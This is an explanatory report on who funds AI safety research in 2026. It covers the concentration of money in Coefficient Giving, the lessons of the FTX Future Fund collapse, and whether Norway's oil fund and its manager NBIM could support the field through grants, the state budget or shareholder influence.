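# Sovereign wealth funds, international organisations and other potential new funders of AI safety research

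## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal activity why it behaves as it does), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and oversight (keeping people able to monitor and correct it). The companies that build the models do a good deal of this work. Universities and small non-profit organisations do much of the rest, and the non-profits rely mainly on grants from philanthropic foundations and private donors.

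A philanthropic foundation is a legal body that holds a donor's money and distributes it for public purposes, usually as grants. Most foundations that fund AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010 and tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Donors in the movement financed most of the early AI safety research. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually filled from oil revenue or budget surpluses and run to earn a return. It is much larger and more cautious than a foundation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from an online platform for funding projects, includes no sovereign wealth funds or international organisations in its table of funders.

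### How the money grew

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million a year. Growth after that was uneven. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety projects roughly $30 million in 2022 and shut down when the exchange went bankrupt that November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and its giving grew more steadily. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* record $2.01 million for a round at the end of 2019 and about $42 million for the two rounds of 2023, including $9.62 million organised by a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants.

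Funding has grown fastest in recent years, mostly because of one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its leaders think a dollar is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan.

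### The funders and their totals

Manifund's table had thirteen rows on 1 November 2026. Three of the larger funders in it are the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries.

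| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Staff statements about the year's commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | The compiler's estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A ceiling for all its causes together |
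| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations and the fund's own chart |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | The compiler's estimate |
| Six smaller funders | $22m | $118m | Mostly estimates and part-year totals |
| **Sum** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 column (409 ÷ 566) and about 54% of the 2026 column (1,000 ÷ 1,852). The field therefore looks much less dependent on its main funder than it was a year ago, even though Coefficient more than doubled its giving.

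Much of that improvement, however, depends on a single row, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2026 goes back up to 62%. The Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

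Funding for 2025 is as concentrated as it would be if 1.8 funders gave equal amounts. For 2026 the equivalent number is 3.0, though the table lists thirteen funders. This number is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share.

### What the table gets wrong

The $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 combines $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, as listed in its public grants database. Both figures change over time. Manifund saw the second fall from $97.0 million within a fortnight, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. The database also omits large grants, including the biggest Coefficient has ever made for AI safety. A reader's comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a tally of effective altruist giving, had already suggested that the database might lack as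 much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, which covers a slightly different set of programmes, lowers its 2025 share only to 69%, so the broad picture does not change.

The 2026 figure has a different weakness, because it counts promised money, some of which is spread over more than one year. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is due to get $68 million over three. Researchers will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026.

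Some money appears twice in the table. Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make its own grants and has a separate row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the smaller funders listed, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Its Manifund account shows $2.77 million for 2026 up to November, compared with $7.05 million for the whole platform. Manifund's compiler doubts that such overlaps change the large numbers, and that seems right given the size of the overlaps.

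Other rows include money for other purposes. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for some biosecurity and other causes; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis that sorted 89 recipients based on their websites, put AI's share of the money at 86%.

The table's larger omissions are governments and companies. It has no row for the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, or for the joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which offers university groups about $1.5 million each.

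No reliable figure exists for the research that AI companies do in-house. A rough estimate from about 2023 put it at $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. It was made by multiplying guesses at the number of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture by typical salaries, then doubling the result for overheads and computing. Anthropic had about 164 employees then, and the companies have grown enormously since. There is also no agreement on which of their work to count, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety research and product development. The 54% is therefore Coefficient's share of only the outside grants that one compiler could trace. Its share of all spending on AI safety must be lower, by an unknown amount.

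### The established funders

**Coefficient Giving** grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, a foundation started in 2011. Good Ventures was set up by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the couple still supply most of the money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds, and 43 of its 119 grantmaking staff work in AI teams. Staff mostly look for grantees themselves, though a few programmes take applications.

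Grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. The largest went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and decisions can be quick. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, as much as Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in all of 2025. A few dozen people choose where more than half of the traceable total goes, and Coefficient names their time as the main limit on its work.

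It also invests in some for-profit AI companies. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't fund AI policy work while holding a financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

**Longview Philanthropy**, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises people who donate at least $1 million a year. It designs their giving strategies and recommends grants, and it also runs some pooled funds. The amount in its row is therefore other people's money. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that sum could have come from many donors or a few.

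**Macroscopic** is a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, previously called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. Its AI work concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. It makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, finds most of them itself and does not answer most unsolicited proposals. It sometimes works with other funders in the table. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on the role of middle-sized countries, offers around $10 million in collaboration with Macroscopic.

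The **Survival and Flourishing Fund** dates from 2019 and has almost no grantmaking staff. It organises rounds in which part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, assess applications on behalf of a donor. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve Recommenders, three of them anonymous, across a general track, a fairness track and a freedom track. About 40 other people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can approve faster grants between rounds. More people decide on grants here than at Coefficient, though very few supply the money.

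### How many donors stand behind the rows

Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the expected total as $34.92 million. When the fund invited applications for 2026, it again named only Tallinn and expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The main round alone came to $63.13 million, for 115 grants. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of that, about what he paid the year before, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying the other $29.03 million.

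The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving nearly doubled, and almost all of the increase came from Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient, the first row of the table. Adding his $29 million to Coefficient's billion raises the 2026 share only from 54% to just under 56%. The effect on the alternatives to Coefficient is bigger. An organisation that Coefficient has turned down can still apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where different evaluators will assess it, but 46% of the money in the main round comes from Moskovitz.

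The same funders recur among the smaller sources of money. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets donors share evaluators and splits each project's cost among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round. At launch, it expected $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also back a fund of just over $10 million that four AI companies set up in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Trace, Manifund's database of past grants, counts more than 800 funders of AI safety, but that count is a poor guide to how many could each keep a laboratory open. The database's totals are also uncertain, because Manifund (2026) fills in best guesses for funders that report nothing.

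Coefficient no longer distributes only Tuna and Moskovitz's money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before, out of a little over $1 billion for all causes. If AI safety received a proportionate share of that money, about $80 million of the $409 million came from these other donors. They still relied on Coefficient's staff to choose the grants.

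Separate donors may also lose money at the same time if AI companies fall in value. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that the fortunes of both Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on the value of these companies, but he gives no figures for either man's holdings.

In the summer of 2026 the bulletin's compiler said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Good Ventures was founded in 2011, Longview in 2018, and Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. The clearest newcomer since then is the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year if spread evenly. But his foundation had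 been supporting AI safety groups since 2023.

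## Why more funders are wanted, and the objections

When one organisation supplies more than half of a field's traceable outside money, the field depends on that organisation's finances, judgement and reputation. AI safety researchers have some experience of the financial risk, because another large donor has already failed.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of the Future Fund's money. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June. AI received $20 million of that, less than biosecurity ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). By September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried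 pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments, but gave no total. Some grantees had already made plans that depended on the money. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) described Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October after winning a $158,000 grant, none of which had arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, and he left the next day.

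Grantees who had already received their money worried instead about having to return it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can sue to recover some of its earlier payments. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several effective altruist organisations, paid back $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the administrators also sought a subpoena for records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit to which FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million.

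By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the administrators had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, which quotes the figure and was written by Molly for Open Philanthropy's legal team. The total covers donations to all causes, so AI safety groups repaid only part of it. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Until then, many grantees had gone two years without being sure they could keep their grants.

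The failure also affected organisations that had never taken FTX money. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced that it would pause most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism for about a month. It expected FTX's former grantees to compete for the same budget, and its own capital had shrunk that year. Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people whom the collapse had left short of money. Its grants included $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalise, and $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans.

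The second funder could reduce the harm from FTX's collapse because it was the larger of the two. If Coefficient failed in 2026, it would leave a gap of about $1 billion. The other funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $850 million between them, and they have their own plans for that money. An exact repeat of FTX is unlikely because a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna have already put part of their wealth into foundations. But their assets could fall in value or they could change their minds, and a grantee with no other backer would then be in much the same position as Kettnaker.

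### One main buyer of research

Coefficient's largest grantees would struggle to replace its funding, even though AI safety research isn't a monopsony (a market with a single buyer). Redwood Research's grant, for instance, is more than $35 million a year. To match that, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend over half of its $63 million main round on Redwood alone.

A funder this large may influence which projects researchers propose, as well as which are rejected. If one programme officer's opinion may decide whether an organisation survives, its researchers have good reason to propose what that officer is likely to want. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because the ideas they drop never appear among rejected applications.

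The field's history offers some support for wanting more funders. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, traces the field's origins to the overlapping communities of transhumanists, effective altruists and the "rationalist" movement around the blog LessWrong. Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, which, according to the chapter, let it spread its strategic preferences through training programmes, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. The chapter also cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". But it is mainly a history, and it doesn't establish that other funders would have chosen different research.

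Coefficient Giving's staff admit in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they were slow to act on their view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. The much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was paying for some of that research before Coefficient caught up. If Coefficient had been twice as large, it would probably have been just as slow. The best argument for creating a second funder of Coefficient's size, rather than doubling Coefficient, is that separate staff may notice what Coefficient's staff miss.

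### Grants that Coefficient cannot make, or that grantees cannot take

Coefficient also knowingly leaves some gaps. Good Ventures declines to fund some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. The staff give the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy.

In other cases Good Ventures would fund a group, but its money would make the group less persuasive, because politicians and officials care who financed the advice they receive. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones.

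A link with effective altruism can also be a burden. Days after FTX failed, Kahn warned in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022) that AI safety could lose money and talented students because of the movement's disgrace. Funding has since grown several times over, but an organisation that relies on one movement's donors may still have to answer for scandals it had no part in.

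New donors have their own ties, which can limit who is able to accept their money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post. Outside evaluators need to be credibly independent of the companies whose models they judge. The OpenAI Foundation's money therefore doesn't make METR less dependent on other donors, even if it greatly increases total funding for the field.

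Campos and Schiff raise the related concern that many existing donors have close social and financial ties to the leaders of AI companies, which could discourage them from funding work that those companies would find hostile. They suggest that a broader base of support would make the field more resilient, and they compare it with the environmental and animal welfare movements, which won wide public backing. A sovereign wealth fund or a United Nations agency would make the field less dependent on a few technology fortunes, but would not win it wide public backing.

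### How an outside dollar releases another

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source. Once a grantee reaches that limit, it can accept more from Good Ventures only if other funders also give more.

Suppose a laboratory limits Good Ventures to half its budget. If other donors give $2 million, Good Ventures can also give up to $2 million, for a budget of up to $4 million. If a new donor then adds $1 million, Good Ventures can give another $1 million too, which raises the maximum budget by $2 million, to $6 million.

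If a grantee will take at most a share *s* of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from other funders lets it accept another *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) dollars from Good Ventures. That is one dollar at a limit of 50%, 67 cents at 40% and 43 cents at 30%. A grantee that wants only a minority of its budget to come from Good Ventures can therefore accept at most one more dollar for each outside dollar. Coefficient Giving has sometimes made the arrangement explicit by offering to match other donors' money one for one.

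However, the second dollar is not always new money for AI safety. If Good Ventures would otherwise have given it to another laboratory, the new donor has only redirected it. The mechanism also doesn't work when the grantee is still below its limit, or when Good Ventures doesn't want to give more.

Coefficient estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last and least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures makes. It gives reasons but no calculation, and the estimate dates from October 2025, before most of the recent growth in AI safety funding. That growth has also weakened another of Coefficient's arguments, that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to limiting climate change as to AI safety. They gave $9–15 billion for climate in 2023. If that has stayed level, it is only about five to eight times the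 amount that Manifund's table shows for AI safety in 2026.

Having more donors does not necessarily mean having more people who make decisions. In 2025 Coefficient's staff were advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety. By 2026 they were advising dozens of funders, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of the staff. Money from one of these donors keeps a grantee within its limit and protects it if Good Ventures withdraws, but does much less about blind spots if Coefficient's staff recommended the grant.

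### A mixed base at FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies set up. The money is meant to expand FAR.AI's research team from 15 people to more than 30 within a year. It will also pay for a group working on technical questions in governance, fellowships for at least 20 people a year, and a third annual workshop.

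FAR.AI expects this mix of funders to help it offer researchers long-term positions, stay independent while working with AI companies and governments, and cope better if one of them withdraws. These are hopes from a fundraising announcement, and they remain untested because no funder has yet withdrawn.

Some of the five funders have also funded others on the list. Coefficient has funded the Georgetown centre, and Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both back the AI Safety Fund. Most of the money may therefore come from three private fortunes and a few AI companies. FAR.AI hasn't published each funder's share, so Coefficient could be supplying more than half. Even so, five separate organisations decided FAR.AI's work was worth supporting, and they are unlikely to all change their minds at once.

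### Whether the field can use more money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend well, given its researchers, organisations and grantmakers. Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety, but there are probably a few thousand. If there are 3,000, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 comes to more than $600,000 per person. Some people who want to spend billions on AI safety have concluded that research cannot absorb that much, and that most of the money should go to political campaigns and mass media.

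More funding can increase research capacity, though. Senior machine learning researchers at the leading AI companies often earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so a laboratory needs a large budget to hire them away, and experiments on advanced models need expensive computing. But recruitment is slow even for well-funded organisations. FAR.AI has $30 million in commitments and plans to take a year to add about 15 researchers. A new funder would probably do more good by promising steady support for five years than by giving the same amount at once.

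The shortage of grantmakers may be more pressing. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world select AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time on strategy and on finding people to start new projects. This takes far more work per dollar than assessing applications. Simply giving Coefficient more money to distribute would add to its backlog, but a donor who brought capable staff from outside the existing funders would reduce it. Hiring such staff may be difficult, because Campos and Schiff find that people with advanced machine learning skills are hard to recruit and keep as grantmakers.

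### Who would choose the grants

A new funder's first grants will probably be worse than those of Coefficient, whose staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. The Future Fund tested outsiders' grantmaking by giving more than 100 of them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and checking their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. By mid-June 2022 the outsiders had made 168 grants and investments worth $31 million. Beckstead and colleagues thought most were opportunities the fund's staff would not otherwise have known about. The staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, even without deferring to the outsiders.

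That is encouraging, but the staff were judging their own programme within months, before most projects could show results. They had also picked outsiders who shared their values. A finance ministry that had never funded AI research would start with much less knowledge.

More funders also mean more chances for someone to support a harmful project. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the chance that at least one approves it is 27% with three funders and 65% with ten.

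By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps good projects. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, three independent funders will all reject it only about 6% of the time. Real funders talk to each other and share assumptions, so both effects are weaker in practice. A handful of large, professional funders who warn each other about dangerous proposals seems better than hundreds acting alone, especially for research that could do harm if published.

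Several funders cost more to run than one. Two of them may pay for the same project, or each may wait for the other to go first, and grantees have to write more applications and reports. Funders can prevent some of this waste by sharing information and using shared platforms such as Lightcone Commons. For a laboratory with one main backer, a little extra paperwork is worthwhile because other funders would help it survive that backer's departure.

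### Money with the wrong label

More money for "AI safety" may not mean more safety research. A grant can also help a company build more powerful AI, which people in the field call a capabilities externality. The case they dispute most is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. As Campos and Schiff explain, critics think the grant sped up AI development by helping OpenAI succeed. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The grant's effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

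The size of FTX's contribution to AI safety depends heavily on what counts as safety funding. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI models and also studies how to make them safe. Counting that investment as safety funding would raise FTX's contribution from the Future Fund's $30 million to $530 million. The same confusion could easily arise with state funds that buy shares in AI companies.

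Many governments and foundations also use the word "safety" for work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation. That work may be worth funding, but a grant for it won't replace a lost grant for research on deceptive models. A list of what a funder's grants pay for is therefore more informative than its headline total.

### Four questions for each possible funder

The arguments for adding funders depend on what kind of funder is added, so the following sections apply the same four questions to each candidate.

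1. May it give? A fund's mandate is the law or set of rules that says what it may do with its money. Some mandates allow only investments that earn a return, and others limit spending to one country or purpose.
2. Why would it give? A body with the power to fund AI safety research still needs a reason to prefer it to everything else it could support. That reason also has to last for the several years that a laboratory needs to hire people and finish its work.
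3. By what route would the money reach researchers? Someone has to find projects, judge them and pay for them. If the funder has no staff who can do this, it will need a partner, and relying on Coefficient would leave the same people choosing.
4. Would the research stay independent? Researchers must be free to publish results that embarrass the funder, or the companies and governments connected with it. They also need to be able to take the money without losing the trust of the people who use their findings.

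## Norway's oil fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, commonly called the oil fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It was worth NOK 19,998 billion, or about $2 trillion, on 31 March 2026, according to *Tangen*, an August 2026 news report by Digi.no. One hundredth of one per cent of that is about NOK 2 billion, or roughly $200 million, as much as Longview hopes to direct to AI safety in 2026. Giving away that much would barely affect the fund, whose value rose by more than NOK 2,200 billion between the end of March and mid-August. But its managers could not give the money to researchers, because Norwegian law leaves that decision to parliament.

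### From oil revenue to the state budget

The fund's money comes from taxes on oil and gas companies, the state's own stakes in petroleum fields and dividends from the energy company Equinor. The Norwegian Government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020) requires the state to pay all this income into the fund after deducting its petroleum-related costs. The Ministry of Finance keeps the fund as a deposit at Norges Bank, the central bank. The bank's investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), invests an equal amount abroad in foreign currency. The ministry has set a target of 70% shares and 30% bonds, with parliament's approval.

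Money leaves the fund only when the Storting, Norway's parliament, votes to transfer it to the state budget. This applies to investment returns too, because the Act counts them as part of the fund's income. The fund also cannot take on obligations to private or public bodies, so it could not sign a grant agreement with a university.

Under a spending rule in place since 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation), according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022). In its 2026 white paper on the fund, the Norwegian Government estimates that return at 3% a year and wants withdrawals in a normal year to stay well below it. The withdrawal for 2026 is about NOK 600 billion, or 2.8% of the fund's value at the start of the year, and pays for about 27% of the state budget. The 3% figure is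 a guideline that does not appear in the Act, so the Storting could legally withdraw more.

### Whether the manager may make grants

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010, last amended in November 2025) requires NBIM to seek the highest possible return after costs. NBIM may buy listed shares, tradable debt, property and renewable energy infrastructure, but it may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list. A non-profit laboratory has no shares to sell, so NBIM cannot invest in one.

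The fund can invest in some of the companies that build advanced AI. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), so its shares now meet the mandate's listing rule. But if NBIM buys them on the exchange, the money goes to the seller, and the purchase does not oblige Anthropic to spend more on safety.

The mandate does give NBIM one power to make grants, and requires NBIM to use it. Norges Bank must contribute to research on matters that affect the fund's long-term return and risk, including research on responsible investment.

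NBIM's *Principles for contributions to research* (2020) limit these grants to three topics: asset pricing and portfolio theory, the working of financial markets, and responsible investment. NBIM invites the ministry to comment on each planned call for proposals before publishing it. Independent professors then assess the proposals, and the chosen institutions normally receive support for three years. NBIM takes no part in running the projects, and the results must be freely available. Researchers with these grants would be well protected from interference.

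IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reported that NBIM gave only $500,000 in total to three projects on corporate governance when the fund was worth about half what it is now. A gift of NOK 2 billion would be about 400 times as large. The ministry also caps NBIM's management costs, which were 0.038% of the fund's value in 2025. If research grants count towards those costs, NOK 2 billion would raise them by about a quarter.

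According to NBIM's responsible investment report for 2025, its academic grants that year supported work on climate finance, natural resources and chief executives' pay, at institutions including New York University and the University of Minnesota. None was for AI safety, but NBIM has added a new subject before. It made its first grants for climate finance in 2017, and its *Call for proposals on climate finance* (2024) invited further work on questions such as whether investors' actions reduce emissions.

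A similar call on AI could fund research on whether companies that allow outside safety testing have fewer costly accidents, or on how liability law changes their behaviour. The results would be useful to people working on AI safety, but most of the money would go to economists. Interpretability research doesn't fit any of the three topics. NBIM also wants researchers with a record of publishing in leading journals, which would count against many young non-profits.

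### The route through the state budget

Anyone seeking a larger sum would have to persuade Norway's politicians. The Storting could move the money into the budget and assign it to a ministry, which could pay researchers directly or through a public agency. NOK 2 billion would be a third of one per cent of the 2026 withdrawal from the fund. The money could also go abroad. Norway has helped pay for an international nuclear fuel bank and for CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccine development.

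The Norwegian Government describes the fund as "not a policy tool for pursuing objectives other than long-term saving" and expects politicians to pursue their other aims through the budget, where AI safety would compete with hospitals, schools and defence. At a debate in August 2026, two former finance ministers from opposing parties, Siv Jensen and Kristin Halvorsen, criticised recent governments for spending oil money too freely. Jensen pointed out that the fund supplied one krone in ten of the budget in her time and now supplies more than one in four.

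Norway already spends public money on AI research, mainly through the Research Council of Norway, the state agency that awards research grants. The council's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* is a call for four to six centres, each with NOK 75–200 million over five years from 2025. The programme could cost between NOK 300 million and NOK 1.2 billion in total.

It is unclear how much of that funds AI safety research. The centres' stated subjects are AI, digital security and the effects of digital technology on society, and any of these could include some safety work. But the call's stated purpose does not mention the control of advanced AI systems. If a tenth of the largest possible budget went to AI safety, that would be NOK 24 million (about $2.4 million) a year.

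Other Norwegian programmes tend to focus on uses of AI. The Research Council and the Swedish research funder Forte (2026) are helping to fund a Nordic call on the responsible use of AI. Only institutions in the participating countries can host projects, so an American or British laboratory could not lead one. *AI for Ocean and Health*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a plan to spend NOK 100 million on a centre that would develop AI for maritime companies.

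The Research Council already has a system for selecting and paying researchers, which many possible new funders lack. Norway could start with much less than NOK 2 billion. A single AI safety centre at the top of the existing range would cost NOK 200 million, or about $4 million a year for five years, and would not require changing the fund's mandate. It would still need the backing of a minister or a group of members of the Storting.

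### What NBIM asks of AI companies

NBIM can also try to influence how AI companies spend their own money. It owns shares in about 7,100 companies, and on 30 June 2026 its holdings included NOK 612 billion of Nvidia, NOK 499 billion of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and NOK 347 billion of Microsoft, according to its continually updated web page *The fund* (2017).

In August 2023 NBIM published *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its view of how companies should develop and use AI. In it, chief executive Nicolai Tangen and head of governance Carine Smith Ihenacho say boards are accountable for the risks, including those to wider society. They want companies to be able to explain how they trained and tested their systems, and to apply extra controls to systems that could do especially severe harm. They also want independent checks and regular audits, and they support comprehensive regulation.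 Much of this overlaps with what AI safety researchers ask for. If companies complied, they would need more outside evaluators, though Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not ask them to fund independent research.

NBIM has given AI less weight than some other subjects. Its *Expectation documents* lists eight formal statements of what it expects from companies, on subjects such as climate change, human rights and tax. None is devoted to AI, though one, *Consumer interests*, includes a short passage on responsible AI and refers readers to the 2023 view.

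NBIM had shared that view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). Smith Ihenacho said then that many boards still had a lot to learn about AI, and NBIM had started by focusing on the use of AI in healthcare. NBIM's report for 2025 lists the subjects it raised with companies, including climate change at 422 meetings and data privacy at 16, but has no separate row for AI.

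Such meetings can have some effect. NBIM studied 59 companies that it had urged to set net zero emissions targets and found that 17% had set science-based targets, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. This is NBIM's assessment of its own work, and it may have approached companies that were already more willing to act. Even if NBIM caused the whole difference, most of the companies it approached had not set such targets.

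NBIM has also helped to change common standards. In 2025 it worked with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to develop guidance on how companies should report their effects on children's rights online. NBIM could work with an AI safety institute on similar guidance for reporting safety tests and serious incidents. That would fit its existing methods much better than a large grant to a laboratory.

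### How NBIM votes

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and a growing number of these concern AI. In June 2026 NBIM backed one at Alphabet, against management's advice. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, describes the proposal as a request for a report on whether weak oversight could let governments misuse Google's cloud and AI services for surveillance or targeting. More than 40 investors had already supported it, but together they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, less than a twentieth of NBIM's holding.

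NBIM also supported all three shareholder proposals at the data analysis company Palantir that month, which ThePrint called exceptional because NBIM usually sides with management. One proposal sought a review of Palantir's effects on human rights (The Next Web, *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir*). A few months earlier, NBIM had voted against a proposal for Microsoft to assess its own human rights checks (Skjeseth, 2025, *Norway*). NBIM judges each proposal separately, so its vote at Alphabet does not commit it to supporting the next AI proposal.

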